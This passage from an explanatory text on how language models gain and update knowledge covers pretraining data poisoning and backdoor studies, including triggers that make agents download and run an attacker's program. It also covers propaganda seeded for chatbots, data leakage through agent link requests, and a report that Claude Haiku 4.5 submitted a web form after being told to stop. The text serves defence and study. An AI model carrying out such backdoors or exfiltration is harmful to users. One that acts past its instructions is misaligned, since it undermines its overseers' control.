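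Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of documents matters instead. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text. The two larger sizes trained on about 20 tokens per weight, and the two smaller sizes on about 10, 20 or 40. Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a fixed trigger string, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the models to write gibberish after the trigger and normally otherwise.

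To measure success, the team compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so gibberish has a very high value. An increase of 50 means noticeably damaged text. With 250 documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which gives these shares for models trained on 20 tokens per weight:

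| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 600 million | 13 billion |
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Planted tokens (250 × 1,680) | 420,000 | 420,000 |
| Planted share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |

The largest model learned the behaviour as well as the smallest, though planted text made up about one in 620,000 of its training tokens, compared with about one in 29,000 for the smallest.

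This seems to conflict with the evidence that rare facts fade between exposures. A likely explanation is that gibberish is unusually easy to learn. A normal model gives random tokens extremely low probabilities, so each planted document produces a huge loss. Learning one simple rule, that any token may follow the trigger string, reduces that loss for hundreds of tokens at once, whereas learning Joan Pettit's name improves the prediction of only a few. The trigger also appears nowhere else, so the model doesn't learn a different response to it from other text.

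The number of planted documents also mattered most in the team's smaller experiments. In one, a model with 6.9 billion weights learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The main experiment tested a simple behaviour, writing gibberish, which users would notice. The team didn't test whether it would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and even the largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones. The figure of 250 documents is for this behaviour in these models, and a more complicated behaviour may need many more.

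### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Later training changes how a model responds to the kinds of text used in that training. If none of that text includes the trigger, the training doesn't directly correct the model's response to it, and developers can't write corrective examples for a trigger they don't know about. In Zhang and colleagues' 2024 experiments, three of four planted behaviours measurably survived later training when the planted text made up 0.1% of the corpus. One of them, producing gibberish after a trigger, survived at 0.001%.

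Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent that meets the trigger downloads a program from the attacker's site and runs it. They trained models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, after replacing 0.1% of the tokens with planted text. They then used only clean data for fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer.

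One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to put where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could already exist on a target's computer. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Weights | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
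| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Each prompt had 32 attempts, so these figures are higher than the chance of the attack working on any one attempt. If every prompt carried the same risk, a chance of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7%. That is still alarming for an agent that runs thousands of commands. Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests, so routine testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

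The most effective documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software fix. Imitation transcripts of an agent obeying the trigger were much less effective. With the file-path trigger, they worked on 3.2% of prompts for the largest model.

The attack also needed far more than 250 documents to work often. A share of 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. With 2,500, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Hu and colleagues didn't try such small numbers with the file-path trigger, which was much stronger.

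In other experiments, later training weakened planted behaviour. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on data that included text favouring one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the training data, it raised the models' preference for the favoured company by about 19 to 21 percentage points. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning.

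Model size therefore had opposite effects in Graf's experiments and Hu's, perhaps because the planted behaviours were of different kinds. A preference between companies shows up in ordinary answers, which later training adjusts heavily, but that training may not change a response to an unusual trigger. None of these experiments on later training used a model with more than eight billion weights, so they don't show how a leading model would respond to it.

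### False beliefs without a trigger

A falsehood can do harm without any trigger, which is a clear concern in medicine. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, cite an earlier study by Alber and colleagues (2025), *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, which compared poisoned models with unpoisoned ones. Clinicians judged the harm in the models' passages without being told which model had written each. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes a different method, in which researchers inserted false medical facts by directly altering 1.1% of a model's weights, an attack that guarding the corpus cannot prevent.

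Reviewing whole passages matters because a model's answer to a direct question can fail to show what else it has learned. Tian and Rizoiu further trained eight existing models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements for each false fact, and trained matching models on true statements. When tested directly, the poisoned models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. The researchers then asked the models yes-or-no questions about groups of cities and used a fixed rule to pick one of eight capitals from the answers. This method produced the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often for the poisoned models than for the truthfully trained ones. But overall accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, partly because inconsistent answers led to a city that was neither the true capital nor the false one.

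They also used real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police in New South Wales had taken legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom faced charges over deliberately lit fires. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. After training on the posts, a model asserted in 15 of 36 answers that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Only 7 of the 15 false answers gave the number 183, so searching for that number would have missed the other 8.

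Training on the truth afterwards doesn't always repair the damage. In one experiment, corrected models chose the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but in only 10.8% of the games, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never trained on the false statements scored 88.4% after the same training on the truth. Accuracy stayed much higher, at 82.7%, when the poisoned text had contained the true statements alongside the false ones, as a web corpus usually would. Falsehoods were much more concentrated in these experiments than they are likely to be in a web corpus. In the bushfire test, the planted passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens.

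### Propaganda written for AI systems

The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to plant beliefs in commercial models. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes it as 150 sites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Decoder reports that one of the sites has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which suggests people are not its main audience. Researchers who studied the network named the tactic "LLM grooming", but they wrote only of a "potential intent" to influence chatbots in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

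In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories spread by the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the stories 33.55% of the time and gave no real answer 18.22% of the time, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. Nilsson-Julien reported in July 2026 that chatbots were still citing Russian propaganda (*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*).

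Chatbots can search the web, so these findings don't show that the stories are in the models' weights. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) attributes the manipulation to training data in its headline, but the NewsGuard report it quotes refers to chatbots' "retrieved data".

A lack of better pages may explain much of the repetition. If only Pravda sites mention an invented story, a search for it will find only those sites, even if nobody set out to manipulate a chatbot. Tests built around such stories will produce high rates of repetition, while the same chatbots may seldom cite the network on well-covered subjects. If so, publishing reliable pages on neglected subjects would help more than hunting for manipulation. But propagandists can exploit the same gaps deliberately, so this explanation doesn't rule out manipulation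 by the network. An audit could test the explanation by recording how many reliable pages each search returned and checking whether errors were concentrated in the searches that returned none.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab research group, looked for the network in Common Crawl. The archive held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly crawl covers roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 articles came from one crawl, they would make up only 0.002% of it. A developer's filters could remove many of them, and deduplication might catch others because the network copies its material.

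DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had learned the Pravda articles, because the training data of the model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, ends in December 2023. The researchers did find that the model had memorized older propaganda. When given the opening sentence of a January 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about alleged biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the researchers could not get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so a page's presence in the crawl is weak evidence that a model has learned it. A model that can recite an article also won't necessarily assert its claims when someone asks about the subject.

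A tester can separate the two routes by asking the same questions with search on and off. A false answer that appears only with search on probably comes from live pages. If it persists with search off, it probably comes from the weights, although the model may have learned it from RT rather than from a Pravda copy. Dates also help, since a model whose training data ended in 2024 can't have learned a story that first appeared in February 2025. The tester can measure the network's influence on live answers by blocking its sites while leaving search on. The strongest test for the weights is again to compare the model with one trained without the pages in question, but usually only a developer can do this. The remedy also depends on the route, since blocking a site in search works immediately but doesn't change the weights.

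### What the defences miss

A developer can record each document's address, crawl date and hash, then use these records to detect files that have changed since collection and to find every document from a source that later proves unreliable. The records can't show whether a page already contained planted text when the crawler copied it. Hash checks also reject files with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes.

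A page's address also doesn't identify who wrote the comments on it. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments during text extraction, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. Either measure would exclude some useful discussion, and neither would stop attackers who publish on their own sites.

Delaying a snapshot gives moderators time to undo bad edits. Carlini and colleagues estimate that holding back a copy of English Wikipedia for a day, rather than five minutes, would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Subtle edits and edits to little-watched articles could still get through, and smaller language editions have fewer moderators. Most of the web has none. Software can compare successive copies of a page and flag new text, but honest updates look the same as planted text. When the Ostley council replaces Martin Cole's name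 with Joan Pettit's, for example, the change is sudden and comes from a single site. Requiring several sites to agree on a change would hold back her name until other sites repeated it, and a network of 150 sites could easily meet that requirement with false text.

Filters have to catch nearly every planted document if a small, fixed number is enough for an attack. A filter that removes 95% of 5,000 planted documents leaves 250. Ordinary quality filters screen out bad writing, so they are likely to miss a well-written falsehood or a backdoor rule stated in plain prose. Having a model rewrite the corpus destroys gibberish, but Graf and colleagues found that about two-thirds of planted claims kept their meaning. Blocking known propaganda sites takes little effort and is worth doing, though it misses new addresses and copies on other sites.

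Developers can also search for triggers by looking in the corpus for rare strings that recur in unrelated documents, or by feeding candidate strings to the trained model and watching for sudden changes in its output. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token strings, far too many to try without clues, and a trigger such as a file path containing a company's name gives no such clue. Souly and colleagues recommend research on detecting backdoors in trained models but didn't test any method. They also cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned responses to prompts that never appeared in its corpus.

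Text added late in training deserves stricter checks because there is less time for clean text to counteract it. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. A developer can stop accepting new web pages some time before training ends and use only sources with a known history in the final stage, when many developers give selected material extra weight. This doesn't remove text planted earlier, and it leaves the model knowing less about recent events. Hu and colleagues say it is still unknown how well a backdoor survives such a final stage.

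They consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect, for example by requiring a person to approve risky commands. This can stop a harmful command whatever triggered it, but it doesn't stop a model from giving a false account of the bushfires.

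## Choosing between retraining and looking things up

A model that still names Martin Cole as mayor of Ostley months after the election needs new information, and so does a model that has never seen a company's internal records. Developers can change the weights by running pretraining again, continuing it, fine-tuning the model on new facts or editing single facts. They can also leave the weights alone and have the model look things up in a private store of documents or on the live web.

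### A new run, or more training on the old model

A new pretraining run starts from random weights and a newer corpus. It updates every subject at once, including those nobody thought to check, but it is the slowest and most expensive method. The model described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* took about six months to develop, including the time to rebuild the corpus and compare designs. A newly trained model still learns little about the last months before its cutoff or about facts that are rare in its corpus, so a new run may not fix the answer about Ostley.

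Continued pretraining resumes next-token training on an existing model with new documents. It costs far less than training a new model from scratch, but *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) calls the standard method, simply training on the documents, ineffective for small collections. This fits the evidence that models need to see a fact many times and in varied text.

Developers therefore have a model write many new texts from the same documents. Yang and colleagues describe one such method, EntiGraph, in *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024). A model lists the people, places and things in a document, then writes about how they relate. GPT-4 turned a collection of 1.3 million tokens into 455 million this way. When the team trained Llama 3 8B on the result, each doubling of the synthetic text raised its score on questions about the original documents by about the same number of points.

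In a later method, the model generates its own strategies for studying each document. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) reports that an eight-billion-weight model trained this way scored 66% on SimpleQA questions based on Wikipedia, compared with about 16% after plain fine-tuning. It scored only 26% on questions about company finances.

In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of training can replace retrieval. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on up to 700 million synthetic tokens based on 265 stories. Four existing recipes all levelled off, leaving accuracy 4.6% below retrieval's. An equal mix of rewritten documents and questions with explained answers reached 67.0% accuracy, which is 2.6% (1.7 percentage points) better than retrieval. The researchers suggest that the documents supply the facts, while the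 questions mainly teach the model how to recall them. Questions about unrelated medical records also helped, which supports this explanation.

Their final recipe beat retrieval in five of six combinations of model and test. They estimate that to match retrieval, a model with 14 billion weights needs 102 times as much synthetic text as the original collection contains, and one with 1.7 billion weights needs 813 times as much. Using the trained models together with retrieval improved on retrieval alone by 9.1% on average, so a developer who can do both has good reason to. However, the stories in the tests never change, while a company would have to generate new text and train again whenever its documents changed.

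Synthetic text might help partly because the model that writes it adds its own knowledge, but that wouldn't help with private records the model has never seen. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) treats the role of this added knowledge as an open question. It cites an experiment in which a model with three billion weights gained from synthetic text even though the model that wrote the text had trained only on the same corpus, so added knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

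Continued pretraining can also damage what a model already knows, and similar facts interfere with each other. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, taught models about invented concepts. Llama 3.1 8B gave correct completions an average probability of 0.889 when it learned a concept alongside the 100 least similar ones, but 0.781 alongside the 100 most similar. A catalogue of near-identical products is therefore hard to learn through continued pretraining. Concepts that a model had learned more strongly also tended to weaken more during later training. To limit forgetting, developers usually mix in some older text. Han and colleagues used 10% ordinary web text.

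### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning a model on facts usually means training it on questions and answers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this cheap. It freezes each weight matrix W and trains two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With an inner width of 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 1/256 as many. A small job can finish within hours. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) says the quality loss is small, but that claim is about fine-tuning in general, and teaching a model new facts is harder.

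The standard evidence on fine-tuning a model on new facts comes from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times, using random sampling and varying the example questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

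The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as it learned the rest. The researchers summarized the pattern as

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

where k and u are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. With half of each, learning all the known examples gives 40.6%. Learning all the unknown ones as well brings accuracy down to 36.4%.

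The damage extended to facts the model had known well. After training only on unknown facts, the model still got 95.6% of its most familiar facts right if training stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 passes. Stopping early or removing the unknown examples avoids most of the harm, but neither helps a developer trying to teach the model those unknown facts.

One possible cause is that the words of a newly learned answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence of this effect. For example, a model fine-tuned on Ostley's election might start naming Joan Pettit as the mayor of other towns.

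More recent work helps predict which facts a model will learn easily. In their experiment with medical identifiers, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi asked the original model for each identifier 50 times with random sampling. If at least one answer was right, they counted the fact as latent knowledge, meaning that the weights held it but the model didn't normally produce it. The model learned latent facts after 2.9 passes on average, compared with 11.4 for the others. By the end it had learned 98.4% of the latent facts and 69.7% of the others.

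Training on one set of gene identifiers also made the model produce 5.8% of the identifiers left out of training. The model is very unlikely to have inferred them, because the numbers are arbitrary. Training probably brought out pairs that were already in the weights, since the model produced left-out identifiers more often where the researchers' sampling test had found latent knowledge. A developer can run the same test before fine-tuning, then train on the facts for which it finds latent knowledge and put the rest in a document store.

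### Editing single facts

Model editing changes selected weights by calculation, usually in seconds or minutes. ROME, a method from 2022, treats one weight matrix W as a lookup table. The model's internal vector k for a subject such as Ostley goes in, and a vector from which later parts of the model draw facts about Ostley comes out. To make the output a new vector v that leads to "Joan Pettit", a simplified version of the method sets

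W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For another subject with vector m, the output shifts by (v − Wk) times kᵀm / (kᵀk), which is zero only if k and m are at right angles. An edit to Ostley can therefore change answers about a neighbouring town with a similar vector. ROME's full formula reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. A successor, MEMIT, edits many facts at once, but *AFCS* (2026), a paper on synthetic training text, notes that neither method works at the scale of a corpus.

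Editing one fact in a model often fails to update the facts that depend on it. If Ostley has a new mayor, the model's answers about the mayor's party and predecessor should change too, while its answer about the town's population should stay the same. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a test of such related facts and found that the leading methods often failed it. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports that, on average, typical methods correctly changed about 62.5% of the facts on this test that should have changed, but got 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same wrong. The test covers only facts close to the edited one, so most of the model's knowledge is probably safer than these figures suggest. Even so, editing is at best a temporary fix for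 a few urgent corrections.

### How retrieval works

Before a model can retrieve text from a private store, software splits each document into passages, often a few hundred tokens long. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Passages on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The software saves each vector in an index with the passage's text, source and date.

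When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector q. The software compares q with the vector p of each passage by cosine similarity:

sim(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

The top of the fraction multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. Vectors pointing the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

Suppose each vector has only three numbers, and the question "Who is the mayor of Ostley?" becomes (2, 2, 1), which has a length of 3. For a passage with the vector (1, 2, 2), also of length 3, the similarity is (2 + 4 + 2) / 9, or 0.89.

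| Passage | Vector | Similarity | Reranker score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: "Martin Cole, mayor of Ostley, opened the library." | (3, 4, 0) | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 2026: "Joan Pettit won May's vote and now leads Ostley." | (1, 2, 2) | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 2026: "Ostley's swimming pool reopens in June." | (2, −1, 2) | 0.44 | 0.05 |

The outdated passage ranks first because similarity measures whether two texts are about the same thing, not whether a text is still true. A system that kept only the top passage would give the model the wrong name.

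Reranking is a second, slower check. A reranker is a model that reads the question and one passage together and scores how well the passage answers it. It is too slow to run on a whole store, so it scores only the best candidates. *RING* (2026) compares systems that include a typical arrangement, in which a reranker cuts ten passages to three. In the example, the made-up reranker scores put the 2026 election result first. A real reranker might not, so the software should also pass on each passage's date.

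In the last step, reading, the software puts the chosen passages before the question in the model's context, and the model writes its answer. If the right passage isn't among them, the model may accurately quote a wrong one.

Vector search can miss exact codes and unusual names, so many systems combine it with keyword search, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists other common failures. Splitting documents into passages can separate a fact from the sentence that explains it, the top few passages may not include everything needed, and the context has room for a limited number of passages. A question such as "How many mayors has Ostley had since 1950?" is especially difficult because the answer may be spread over a dozen documents.

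Adding a document to a private store means computing a few vectors, which takes seconds, so the store can be up to date within minutes. The main drawback is that the model has to process retrieved text for every question.

Retrieval also helps with text the model has already trained on. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 million to three billion weights and gave them stores of web text to search. Stores made from the models' own training data provided 72–92% of the benefit of stores made from new text. A store with one token per weight typically gave 91% of the largest gain they measured. The tests covered general reasoning, science and trivia, where many pages may help with the same question. A company can't leave out most of its documents on that basis, since the answer to a question about one contract may appear in only one file.

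### Model size and search

Live search leaves the indexing to a search engine and is the quickest way for a model to get information about public events. How soon new information becomes available depends on how soon the search engine finds the page, and each search adds waiting time and more text for the model to read. The most common failures are outdated pages, irrelevant results and poor queries. The query leaves the company's systems, so it shouldn't contain private information.

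Search can compensate for a model's smaller size. On short factual questions, the Alice AI team's small model with search beat a larger model without it. For such questions, a company may get more from adding search to a cheap model than from paying for a bigger one. But the comparison didn't include the larger model with search, so it doesn't show that size stops mattering once a model can search.

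Singh and colleagues' results suggest that a model's size still matters when it can look things up. In their experiments, retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer more in smaller models, but it raised multiple-choice accuracy more in larger, better-trained ones. Raising the correct answer's probability doesn't improve accuracy if a wrong answer remains the most likely.

The Alice AI team also argues that background knowledge helps a model write good queries. Suppose a user asks who can overrule Ostley's planning decisions. A model that knows how local government works can search for the body that hears planning appeals, while one without that knowledge may just search for the user's words. The team adds that complex requests can need several searches, which slow the answer down and fill the context with irrelevant text. It presents these points as reasons for still training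 its model on broad factual knowledge, not as measured results.

### When a page contradicts the weights

Researchers use the term "knowledge conflict" for cases where the text in a model's context contradicts the knowledge stored in its weights. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of telling a model that the capital of France is London, then asking it for the capital. The paper cites work from 2021 in which models often gave their memorized answers. In later experiments, models did the opposite, and the difference seems to depend partly on how plausible the text is. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), the 2021 researchers swapped names in existing passages, which could leave the text incoherent. When another team used fluent passages that supported the false answer, models followed them 96% of the time.

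*Three Regimes* reports a similar result from its own tests. Four of the five models followed a single contradicting passage in at least 94% of cases when nothing had first prompted them to state their own answers. A model that reads one clear page about Ostley's election will therefore probably name Joan Pettit, but it would probably also repeat a false name from an equally fluent page.

A retrieved passage can also cause errors when it doesn't contradict what the model learned in training. *Three Regimes* cites a study of six models in which adding a passage often changed answers that had been right. A model might correctly name the director of *The Dark Knight*, then fail after reading an unrelated passage about medieval poetry. In over 60% of such cases, the models did not use the answer they had learned in training. The software should therefore supply no passage when none is relevant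 enough. In the Ostley example, a minimum similarity of 0.6 would exclude the swimming pool passage.

A company can test its system by choosing questions that the model answers correctly without help, then asking them again with a correct page, a false page or an irrelevant one added to the prompt. The changes in accuracy show how much the model depends on the quality of its search results.

### Keeping facts out of the weights

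A model whose weights held few facts would have little stored knowledge to conflict with the pages it retrieves. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) tried to build such a model in *Knowledgeless Language Models* by hiding names during pretraining. Software replaced the names of people, places, organizations and other entities with labels, so "Joan Pettit is the mayor of Ostley" might become "PERSON46 is the mayor of GPE86" (GPE is a standard label for countries, cities and states). The labels were consistent within a document but not between documents, so the model could learn how sentences work without learning who governs which town. When the model is used, software masks the names in the question and the retrieved pages, then restores them in the answer.

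Without supporting text, a knowledgeless model with three billion weights recalled very few facts. It scored 3.8% on a factual test, compared with 40.3% for an ordinary model trained on the same text. With passages from Wikipedia, the knowledgeless models did better. The table shows results for models with 1.7 billion weights trained on 10 billion tokens.

| Test, with retrieved passages | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model | Relative gain |
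|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35.7 | 44.9 | 26% |
| TriviaQA | 52.8 | 63.4 | 20% |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 79.6 | 84.2 | 6% |

The paper claims gains of 20–25% on all three tests, which is wrong for FEVER. The knowledgeless models also declined to answer more often (on 19% of Natural Questions, compared with 11%), which is useful if the evidence is missing.

These results don't show that a leading model would benefit. The largest model had three billion weights, no model trained on more than 20 billion tokens, and the researchers fine-tuned each one for each test. The method also requires training a model from scratch, because continuing to train an ordinary model on masked text reduced its recall only from 34.1% to 28.5%. The masking missed about 13% of names, and it can give "Joan Pettit" and "Mayor Pettit" different labels, so the model may treat them as two people.

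When Cohen and colleagues let the models decide whether to search, the knowledgeless models searched more often and gave fewer unsupported answers. This doesn't refute the Alice AI team's argument about queries, because most of these questions contain the words needed to find the answer in Wikipedia. A model that didn't know what a planning appeal was would have more trouble with the question about Ostley. A knowledgeless model may suit a system that only answers from supplied documents, but a general assistant also needs background knowledge.

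### Which method to use

Retrieval takes less computation to set up than training, but it adds computation to every question. A rough estimate shows when training might use less overall. A model performs about two calculations per weight for each token it reads or writes, and about six for each token it trains on. For a model with eight billion weights, retrieving five passages of 300 tokens therefore adds 2.4 × 10¹³ calculations per question. In Han and colleagues' largest runs, training on 700 million tokens took about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations, and having a model with 70 billion weights write the text took another 9.8 × 10¹⁹. Together, that is as many calculations as retrieval would add over about 5.5 million questions. A help desk with 10,000 questions a day would need about 18 months to reach that total, and many of its documents would have changed by then.

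Privacy and the need for sources should come first in the decision, because they can rule out a method however cheap it is.

| Method | Rate of change it suits | Private records | Can show a source | Volume of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pretraining run | Stable for years | No | No | Very high, across all subjects |
| Continued pretraining | Stable for many months | Only if every user may see them | No | Millions of questions about one collection |
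| Fine-tuning | Stable, and half known to the model already | Only if every user may see them | No | Many questions of the same kind |
| Editing | A few urgent corrections | Only if every user may see them | No | Any, until a better fix is ready |
| Private store | Changes daily or hourly | Yes, with permission checks before retrieval | Yes, the passage | Low to high, with a cost for every question |
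| Live search | Public facts that may change at any time | No, because queries leave the company | Yes, the web page | Low to medium, or high if the delay and cost are acceptable |

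## Connecting the model: search, browsers and other tools

A model connected to the internet reaches it only through other software. The model writes tool calls, and the software sends the requests and puts the replies into the model's context, as in the search for Ostley's mayor.

### One question through the loop

Before the model starts, the software adds a description of each available tool to its context, with the tool's name, its purpose and the information a call must contain. Training has taught the model to write a call in a fixed format when a tool would help. A search call might look like this:

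`{"type": "search", "query": "mayor of Ostley 2026"}`

The software recognizes the format, runs the search and adds the results to the model's context. The model may then write another call. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of a call, or when the software reaches a limit on time, calls or tokens.

OpenAI's developer guide *Web search* lists three kinds of call: searching, opening a page and finding text within it. Suppose a user asks who the mayor of Ostley is and when the council next meets in public. The table treats the model and the software that runs it as one system.

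| Step | What enters the system | What leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks | The question and any attached files | Nothing |
| The model writes a search call | Nothing | The query, to the search engine |
| The results arrive | Titles, addresses and short extracts | Nothing |
| The model opens the council's page | The text of the page | The page's address and the requesting machine's network address, to the council's server |
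| The model looks for "meeting" in the page | Nothing new, if the software searches the copy it has fetched | Nothing |
| The model answers | Nothing | The answer and its links, to the user |

The search query can reveal more than the user expects, because the model writes it from everything in its context. If the user has attached a letter about a fence dispute, the neighbour's name might end up in the query.

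With OpenAI's tool, the model normally decides whether to search, and developers can set roughly how much text from the results it receives. They can also ask for a list of every page the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of pages it cites. An auditor needs the longer list, since a page can influence an answer that doesn't cite it.

### Why reading is never purely passive

A requested URL can carry private data, such as the user's email address, to whoever runs the site. The user may not notice, because an embedded image or a link preview is enough to trigger the request.

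A list of trusted sites gives only partial protection. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that many reputable sites have links that forward visitors elsewhere, so a request can start at a trusted address and finish on an attacker's server. OpenAI instead checks whether the exact address is in an index built by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations. An address the crawler has already found in public is unlikely to contain anything from a private conversation, so the agent can load it automatically. For any other address, the software warns the user or has the agent try a different site. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the same mechanism covers the company's Atlas browser and Deep Research tool.

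In principle, data could still get out through the choice of pages. Suppose an attacker publishes 26 pages, one for each letter, and waits for the crawler to index them. An agent could then spell out a name by opening them in the right order, without requesting any unusual address. Each choice would carry about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26). Limiting the number of requests would slow this down, but would also hinder legitimate research.

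Requests can also change things on the server. Web standards distinguish requests that fetch a page from requests that submit data, and software can block the second kind. But some sites use ordinary links to confirm a subscription or cancel an appointment. If the browser is logged in, the server attributes the request to the account holder. Instructions may not prevent a submission either. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form after being told to stop before that step.

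### Levels of access

| Level | What the model can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | Use its weights and any documents supplied to it | It can't find anything newer |
| Cached web | Search and read stored copies of pages | Pages may be old or missing |
| Approved sites | Read live pages from a fixed list | The list may lack the right page |
| Open web | Read any public page | Any server may receive data from it |
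| Acting with accounts | Log in, send, buy and submit | Mistakes take effect at once, in the user's name |

Developers can choose most of these levels with a setting. OpenAI's *Web search* page for agents lists three modes: live (the default), cached and disabled. If a developer leaves out the search tool, users can't turn it on by asking for a search in the prompt. Developers can list up to 100 domains as approved sites. Companies that choose the cached web have to accept gaps, because OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* guarantees neither full coverage nor a refresh time for any particular page. The agent mode in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, is at the highest level. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the agent views pages, clicks and types inside the user's own browser.

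The order reflects how much the model can affect the outside world, not the quality of what it reads. Cached pages can still contain false information, and a model may answer a tax question better from three official sites than from the whole cached web.

An assistant that answers questions from a company handbook needs no internet access, because the software can retrieve the right passage from a private store. With an internet connection, other companies' holiday rules could enter the context and confidential text could leak. If a task needs both private records and the public web, OpenAI advises developers to run the two lookups in separate requests.

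A model researching a news question needs read-only access to the open web. A cached page may be older than the event, and nobody can list in advance which sites will have the best account of it. The model doesn't need the user's files or passwords, so the software shouldn't supply them.

Applying for a parking permit on the Ostley council's website requires an account. The software should let the agent log in only to that site, and should submit the form only after the user has checked it. If the council also offers a downloadable form, the model can fill it in without an internet connection and the user can send it, which is safer and almost as convenient.

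### From WebGPT to browser agents

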